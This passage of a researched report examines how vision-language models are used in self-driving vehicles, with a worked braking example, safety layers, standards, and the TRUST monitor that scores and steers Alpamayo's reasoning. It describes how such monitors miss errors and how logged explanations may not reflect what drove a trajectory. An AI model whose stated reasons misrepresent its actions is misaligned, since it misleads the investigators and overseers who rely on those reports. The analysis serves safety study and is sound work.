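A model that relies on the car's own speed, or on the final image, would give the same answers for both clips. A model that has learned only what drivers usually do might predict the gap correctly for the usual action but incorrectly for the other. The simulator can run both actions, so a language model would not be needed to supply the correct answers.

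The predictions would also have to affect the driving. To test this, researchers could use a probe to find the direction in the model's activations that represents the lead car's speed, then shift the activations along it from 15 towards 10 m/s. The predicted gap should shrink and the planned trajectory should slow down, while shifts of the same size in random directions should do neither. If shifting along the probe's direction had no effect, they could copy activations from one clip of the pair into the other, which doesn't require finding the right direction.

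Training has improved the world model if the version given the correct extra material makes these predictions better than the other two versions, in new scenes and for actions missing from its training data. Its trajectories must also change with its predictions. Existing studies have run parts of this test. LMGenDrive's developers removed the prediction task, Peng and colleagues trained on the same scenes without the counterfactual text, and Oh and Lee hid the cause of the accident. Only Oh and Lee tested what the model had understood, and their extra training made no clear difference to the result.

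## What do the findings mean for vehicles that use such models?

None of the tests so far examined the software of a car on sale or a robotaxi in service. Whether their findings matter on the road depends on what companies use these models for and which other systems in the vehicle can overrule them.

### Who uses the models, and for what

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a VLM in a working driverless service. It describes two networks side by side. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and reacts quickly. A "Driving VLM", which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's trajectory. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the VLM can signal that the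 robotaxi should turn around or take another route, even though the lane beside the fire may be physically clear.

Waymo relies on the VLM for little more than this. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes VLMs as too slow for real-time control and lacking in spatial awareness on their own. That fits the published tests of other models, although Waymo gives no measurements. A separate system in the vehicle checks every planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

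*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) includes a diagram in which the VLM passes its output, which Waymo calls "hints", to the decoder as embeddings rather than text. Embeddings are lists of numbers, like the activations that researchers probe, so questioning the VLM might reveal little about what the decoder receives. Waymo does not disclose in these documents how often the hints change the trajectory, or how the vehicle drives when a hint is wrong.

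A vehicle can have a language model on board without using it to drive. Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi, for example, uses Gemini as a voice assistant for passengers, according to Infobae's *Waymo estrena Ojai* (2026).

Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which supplied much of the evidence on stated reasoning, mostly work outside the vehicle. Nvidia (2026) calls them "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and used about 76 GB of memory in Nvidia's test with seven cameras. Developers can use these models to label recordings, grade other models, or train a smaller model that fits in a car. They can also pass an Alpamayo model's trajectories and explanations to another planner, as Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports.

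Nvidia is also moving towards direct control. It reports that Alpamayo-R1 drove on city streets in a test, taking 99 milliseconds per plan. In October 2026, Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model designed to plan ten times a second inside the vehicle.

Commercial plans for Nvidia's software have advanced quickly. In January, Nvidia (2026) listed Lucid, Jaguar Land Rover and Uber only as "showing interest" in Alpamayo. By October, Volvo Cars was adopting the Alpamayo Stack driving software, and the ride-hailing company Bolt had chosen it for a planned fleet of at least 25,000 robotaxis. But Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European projects was yet running as a full commercial service, and that most still needed regulatory approval. Nvidia did not specify in its announcement which Alpamayo model,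 if any, the Stack runs in the vehicle.

Information is similarly limited for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driver must supervise the driving system at all times (level 2 automation). Nvidia describes the car's driving software as an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data into driving decisions, alongside a conventional safety system. It does not disclose whether the network includes a language model.

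Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are also developing end-to-end networks and claim that they can reason like humans, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). An end-to-end network need not contain a language model, so it is unclear from this description whether theirs do. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* treats Waymo's additional sensor module as a real difference from Tesla's system. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the publication that milliseconds matter when something appears from behind a parked car.

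In China, Li Auto and XPeng have announced VLAs for cars they sell to the public. These cars would come closest to the systems in the tests, but an announcement does not show how much of the trajectory comes from the model or what can override it.

The published findings may not apply to any of these products, because a small model that learns from a large one can lose abilities or gain new ones. Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 answered questions about causes far worse than Cosmos-Reason2, and Nvidia now lists Cosmos-Reason2-8B as the model it built Alpamayo-1.5 from. So the driving model lost much of the original model's ability to answer such questions, though it may have lost only the ability to answer in the right format.

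Newer models may also be better, but Nvidia's own figures suggest modest progress. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times the size of Alpamayo-1.5, yet its best-of-six trajectory error on difficult scenes is only slightly lower, at 0.911 m compared with 0.916 m. On Nvidia's benchmark of reasoning about unfamiliar scenes, it scores 0.433 and Alpamayo-1.5 scores 0.414, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is not a driving model, scores 0.502. In simulation, Alpamayo 2 Super scores 1.50 ± 0.13 and Alpamayo-1.5 scores 1.37 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap.

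### A wrong speed, followed to the brakes

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 20 m behind a car driving at 5 m/s. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is

20 / (10 − 5) = 4 s

The best VLM in Winter and colleagues' test had an average error of 10.5 km/h for another vehicle's speed, which is 2.9 m/s. If a model overestimates the lead car's speed by that much, it puts the lead car at 7.9 m/s and the time to collision at

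20 / (10 − 7.9) ≈ 9.6 s

Whether this causes a crash depends on how the planner uses the estimate. Suppose the planner decides to brake when the estimated time to collision falls to two seconds, and the brakes take half a second to act. The table gives the actual gap when the planner decides to brake and the constant deceleration the vehicle then needs to avoid hitting the lead car.

| Estimated speed of lead car | Estimated time to collision at the start | Gap when the planner decides to brake | Braking needed |
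|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (correct) | 4 s | 10 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| 7.9 m/s (too high) | 9.6 s | 4.2 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 2.1 m/s (too low) | 2.5 s | 15.8 m | 0.9 m/s² |
| 10 m/s (same as ego vehicle) | never | none | – |

Overestimating the speed of the car ahead makes the vehicle brake late, so it needs an emergency stop instead of gentle braking. On a dry road with good tyres, it might just stop in time, but on a wet road it would probably hit the car ahead. Underestimating the speed makes the vehicle brake early, which is harmless here but could surprise a driver behind it.

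The error in the bottom row is the most dangerous. When told the ego vehicle's speed, several general VLMs tended to assign that speed to the other car. A model that does this calculates that the gap is not closing, so the planner never brakes.

The example assumes that the error stays the same as the gap closes. If the model's errors varied at random from frame to frame, the planner could average them out within a second or so. But an error caused by a bias toward certain answers or by the look of the street would persist, because the street looks much the same half a second later. An average error of 10.5 km/h is also a poor guide to how often a model is this far off for a moving car, since more than half the vehicles in that test were stationary.

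### What the rest of the vehicle would catch

Radar measures closing speed directly, so it would measure 5 m/s whatever the VLM estimated. Lidar measures distance. In the first half second, the measured gap would shrink from 20 m to 17.5 m, which also gives 5 m/s. If each distance was wrong by 5 cm, the calculated speed would be off by at most 0.2 m/s. A simple rule that brakes based on the measured closing speed would prevent this crash without the VLM.

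Wheel sensors would not prevent it, because they measure only the ego vehicle's speed. A vehicle with only cameras would have to estimate the closing speed from the images. A conventional program might do this by measuring how fast the lead car's image grows. The image grows by about 14% in the first half second, which is a strong signal if the program tracks it accurately. A camera-only system can therefore have an independent check, but the same glare or fog could cause both the check and the VLM to fail.

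The next table extends this reasoning to other errors from the tests.

| Error | What could catch it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speed of another vehicle | Radar, lidar, or separate tracking in the images | Bad visibility in a vehicle with cameras only |
| Wrong ego speed | Wheel sensors | Wheels that lock or spin |
| Missed pedestrian | Lidar or a separate detector | Which way the person is about to go |
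| Misread traffic light | A separate light detector | An unusual or temporary signal |
| Wrong cause behind a correct action | Nothing at that moment | The wrong action when the true cause changes |
| Explanation that did not guide the action | Nothing in the vehicle | A misled investigator |

Distance sensors are more useful for catching errors about position and speed than errors about what signs or gestures mean. Waymo uses cameras to read street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and it uses the VLM for scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. If the VLM misreads the officer's signal as permission to proceed, lidar may correctly show that the way is clear, and a collision check would not flag the plan until someone else moved.

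The burning vehicle raises the same problem. The VLM is valuable there because the rest of the system might not detect a reason to stop, but this also means the system would not detect the VLM's failure to send its hint. A safety layer can make the vehicle safer than its VLM in ordinary traffic and still not protect it in the rare cases the company added the VLM to handle.

Some safety layers use more than simple rules. Waymo describes its validation system as AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", along with hard limits based on physics. A learned check can recognize more kinds of danger than a rule can, but it might also miss the same dangers as the system it checks, especially if both learned from the same recordings.

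### An explanation in the crash report

Nvidia promotes Alpamayo's written explanations as a way to make decisions "inspectable and auditable". It says developers can use the model's outputs to connect what it observed with the action it chose. Experiments that changed models' stated reasoning suggest that this connection holds only sometimes, and hardly at all for some models.

Suppose a car hits a cyclist after its model wrote "Slow down for the cyclist ahead" in the log but planned the trajectory from the car's recent motion, uninfluenced by that sentence. An investigator reading the log might conclude that the model detected the cyclist in time and that the braking was at fault. Engineers would then adjust the brakes or the planner, and the same crash could happen again.

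The investigator could test this by rerunning the model on the recorded data, once with the cyclist erased from the images and once with the sentence changed, to see whether the trajectory depended on either. These tests would give better evidence than the explanation, but they require the original sensor data, the exact version of the model and any random numbers it used. The investigator could not run them if the company had stored only the explanation.

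Explanations can still be useful in a log. A report of a cyclist on an empty road reveals an error whatever the trajectory did.

### Errors that start outside the vehicle

Offline use prevents a slow or unreliable model from directly controlling the vehicle, and people can check its output before a vehicle uses it. But its errors can still affect the vehicle through training. Nvidia's labelling program first derives manoeuvres such as braking from the vehicle's recorded motion. A VLM then writes the cause of each manoeuvre, with no human annotation. The manoeuvre labels should be reliable because they come from measurements, but writing the causes requires causal reasoning, which the models in CausalDriveBench lacked.

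A label that gives the wrong cause does not necessarily make the trained model drive badly, since the manoeuvre may still be right. It does harm if the model learns to brake for the parked van named in the label and not for the child beside it. Human reviewers could check a random sample for such errors and concentrate on scenes with several possible causes, where a label that sounds right is most likely to be wrong.

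Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and its "Critic", which looks for bad driving, on the same Foundation Model. The company warns that without a good critic, the driver would in effect be evaluating itself. That risk is harder to rule out when all three share a model. If all three wrongly predict how pedestrians behave near a stopped bus, the simulator may generate unrealistic pedestrians, the driver may learn to pass them too fast, and the critic may not flag the mistake. Waymo's real driving can reveal such errors, provided that people or independent measurements also look for those the critic misses.

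### Testing in a world that reacts

In an open-loop test, the model's decisions have no effect on the recording it sees. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic does not react to the vehicle. In a closed-loop test, each decision changes what happens next. If the vehicle in the example brakes too late, the gap is smaller in the following frames, and the test eventually ends in a collision or an emergency stop.

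Researchers could easily turn the example into such a test by keeping the gap at 20 m, running the scene with the lead car at 2, 5, 8 and 10 m/s, and checking that the ego vehicle brakes earlier for slower cars. They could then change the colour of the lead car and the type of street, which should make no difference. Repeating these runs with the radar switched off would show whether the VLM contributes anything to the correct response or whether the response depends entirely on the radar.

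Generated simulation extends testing to events that are hard to record. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, that can produce camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. These scenes can reveal failures in a driving system, but passing them is weaker evidence that the system is safe, because nobody has enough recordings of elephants on roads to check that the simulated one behaves like a real one.

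### Checking for disagreement on the road

Tests before release cannot cover every scene, so a vehicle also needs checks while it drives, such as comparing the VLM's outputs with sensor measurements. If the VLM reports a closing speed of 2 m/s and radar measures 5 m/s, the planner should use the radar value and log the disagreement. A separate program should make this comparison, because the general VLMs tended to accept a false speed given in the prompt.

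This works only for claims that a program can read. A VLM that passes embeddings to a decoder doesn't output an explicit speed, for example, so developers would have to train a separate output for the quantities they want to check. Even then, the decoder could use information in the embeddings that the separate output doesn't include.

A vehicle could also check whether the VLM received enough information to make a claim. For each question in DriveAnswer, the benchmark that rewards abstaining, Nguyen and colleagues specify the evidence that any answer requires, such as several time steps for a question about motion. A vehicle could apply the same rule without judging the image. If a camera fault leaves the VLM with a single recent frame, a program can discard the VLM's output about movement. The rule would not help when the vehicle has all the frames but a lorry blocks the view.

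### TRUST, a monitor for reasoning

A monitor can also examine the model's stated reasoning before the vehicle acts on it. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built one called TRUST and tested it on Alpamayo-1.5. It is a separate VLM with 4 billion parameters that sees the same images and reads the explanation as Alpamayo writes it. After each token, it estimates

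V = P(the finished explanation will be correct | images, text so far)

To train TRUST, the researchers had Alpamayo write six explanations for each scene and kept the scenes in which the explanations contradicted one another. A large VLM then judged each explanation as correct if the images supported its claims and the proposed action suited the scene. TRUST learned to predict these judgments from about 49,000 explanations.

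When V falls below a threshold, TRUST also steers the text. It takes the ten tokens that Alpamayo is most likely to write next and changes their probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β (g − ḡ))

Here g is TRUST's log-odds score for the explanation if it continues with that token, and ḡ is the average of g over the ten tokens. The researchers set β to 15 for driving, so if one token scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 4.5. Alpamayo's weights do not change.

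In one scene, Alpamayo planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the vehicle was turning left and its arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted a correct explanation, the model planned to slow down, and its best-of-six error fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m. This shows why correcting the text could help, though the researchers chose the scene as an illustration.

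TRUST's verdicts matched the judge's on 88.9% of 730 explanations. Always answering "correct" would have matched on 75.9%. TRUST flagged 86% of the wrong explanations and 10% of the right ones, so about a quarter of its warnings were false alarms. A vehicle that stopped at every warning would be unusable, which is one reason to correct the explanation instead.

The next table compares ordinary Alpamayo with TRUST and with a simpler method that takes about as long. In the simpler method, Alpamayo writes four explanations and uses the one that TRUST rates highest. The collision counts are calculated from the percentages that Karnik and colleagues report.

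| | Unsteered | Best of four | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations judged correct | 75.9% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| Collisions in all 888 simulated clips | 144 | 145 | 136 |
| Collisions in the 300 hard clips | 46 | 46 | 32 |
| Collisions in the other 588 clips | 98 | 99 | 104 |

The 30% reduction in collisions that the researchers highlight applies only to the hard clips, in which the unsteered model had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path. The reduction across all the clips was too small to distinguish from chance. The rise from 98 to 104 in the other clips may be chance too. But on the road there is no way to tell in advance which kind of situation a vehicle is in, so the overall result is the better guide to what TRUST would achieve there.

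The gain on the hard clips may also come partly from general caution. With TRUST, the number of statements Alpamayo produced about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066. On average, it drove 2.6 m/s faster than the human driver without TRUST and 2.3 m/s faster with it. Any method that slowed the vehicle would have brought its driving closer to the human's. Adding the same number of braking statements at random moments would show how much of the gain depends on correct reasoning.

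TRUST would probably not catch the speed error in the worked example. The instructions to its judge describe four camera images from a single instant and state that one instant cannot establish motion. The judge could check whether a car was in the right lane or a light was red, but it had no good way to tell whether the car ahead was moving at 5 or 8 m/s. A monitor trained on such verdicts is therefore unlikely to learn to detect this kind of error.

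The verdicts are another weak point because a VLM supplied them for both training and testing. The improvement does not depend on that one judge, since the share of correct explanations also rose, from 67.8% to 79.5%, in 100 scenes judged by a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But by GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts, TRUST caught only 71% of the wrong explanations.

In its present form, TRUST is also too slow to use while driving. Each step took 2.3 seconds on a data-centre processor, during which the ego vehicle in the example would travel 23 m, more than the gap to the car ahead. Much of the delay comes from steering, which requires TRUST to score ten possible tokens at a time. Using it only to raise warnings would be quicker.

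Correcting the reasoning helps only if the model acts on it. Karnik and colleagues also applied TRUST to DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69% to 90%, but the robot's success rate stayed at about 78%. Even replacing the reasoning with gibberish did not reduce the success rate. Developers of a driving model would therefore have to show that editing its reasoning changes the trajectory as intended before counting such a monitor as a safety measure.

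### What standards and regulators ask for

In the worked example, no part of the vehicle is broken. The older standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, mainly covers faults such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. A VLM that misjudges speed, or that relies on patterns learned in training instead of the current scene, closely fits this description. Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to find the conditions that trigger such hazards and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they have not identified.

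ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including its training data and the evidence that it is safe. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that an autonomous vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each step. These documents describe what developers should argue but let them choose much of the evidence. A developer could include results from probes and from controlled changes to the model's input or reasoning, or could try to make the case with driving tests alone.

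Nvidia claims that Alpamayo's explanations support safety work in line with ISO/PAS 8800. A safety case that uses an explanation as evidence of why the vehicle acted would also need evidence that the action depended on the explanation.

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations require approval before a type of vehicle goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, combines driving tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety work. The audit lets an authority ask how a model reaches its decisions, if it has the expertise. UN negotiators have also been drafting a broader regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service.

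In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. These reports describe what a vehicle did, so they would reveal a model's error only after it had contributed to a crash, and only if the company had kept the data needed to trace it.

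Rules and standards in this field change often, so a developer would have to check the current text of each. Companies can also gain or lose from regulators' choice of what evidence to demand. Axios points out that the safety bar Waymo recommends favours a company with a long head start and a large store of driving data.

### Road miles or mechanisms

One position is that vehicles should be judged by how they behave on the road. Passengers and pedestrians need a vehicle that does not hit anyone, whatever happens inside its network. Human drivers are licensed without brain examinations, and they also explain their actions poorly. If a company adds radar and a safety layer, the VLM's errors may never affect how the vehicle drives, and testing the VLM alone would then make the vehicle look more dangerous than it is.

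Waymo's record is the best evidence for this view. According to Tsui, its vehicles had 82% to 92% fewer crashes over more than 170 million miles without a human driver than average human drivers in the same cities, depending on crash severity. These are the company's own figures, but they cover far more driving than any benchmark. They also suggest that a VLM with limited spatial awareness can be part of a safe vehicle.

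The opposing position is that road miles reveal too little about rare events. Suppose one particular misunderstanding causes a death once in 100 million miles. In 170 million miles, it would cause 1.7 deaths on average, and the chance of seeing none at all is

e^(−1.7) ≈ 18%

A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the flaw did not exist. Companies also update their software far more often than once every 100 million miles, and an update to the VLM could introduce a flaw that was not there during the earlier miles. The record is for Waymo's whole system, so it is not evidence about a car with a similar VLM and no lidar, or about a VLA that plans the trajectory itself.

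Evidence about mechanisms could fill part of this gap. If developers knew that a vehicle braked because it had measured the closing speed, they could expect it to brake on an unfamiliar street too, but if it braked because the street looked like one where people brake, they should expect failures wherever danger looks different. They can test which explanation is right in an afternoon with an experiment on matched scenes. Finding out from driving on real roads might take years and would involve crashes.

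However, such evidence is not yet sufficient on its own, because probes and interventions have limits. No one can examine a VLA and certify that it will handle a scene it has never encountered. The available methods are better at exposing specific faults, such as an answer that stays the same when the image is removed or a trajectory that does not depend on the model's stated reason for it.

Waymo's practice suggests that the two positions are less opposed than they seem. The company insists that nothing can replace driverless miles, but it rejects networks that go straight from images to steering because their decisions are hard to understand. Its own networks have to output explicit representations of objects, road layouts and trajectories, which a separate system can check while the vehicle drives.

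The amount of evidence a developer needs about a VLM's mechanisms should therefore depend on what the VLM can do unchecked. If the vehicle has a working radar and a tested braking rule, the VLM's estimate of the speed of the car ahead may be almost irrelevant. But the vehicle may rely on the VLM alone to interpret an officer's hand signal, and ordinary driving will contain few examples to test. In that case, the developer should have to show that the vehicle responds to the signal itself, for instance by changing only the officer's gesture and checking that the trajectory also changes.
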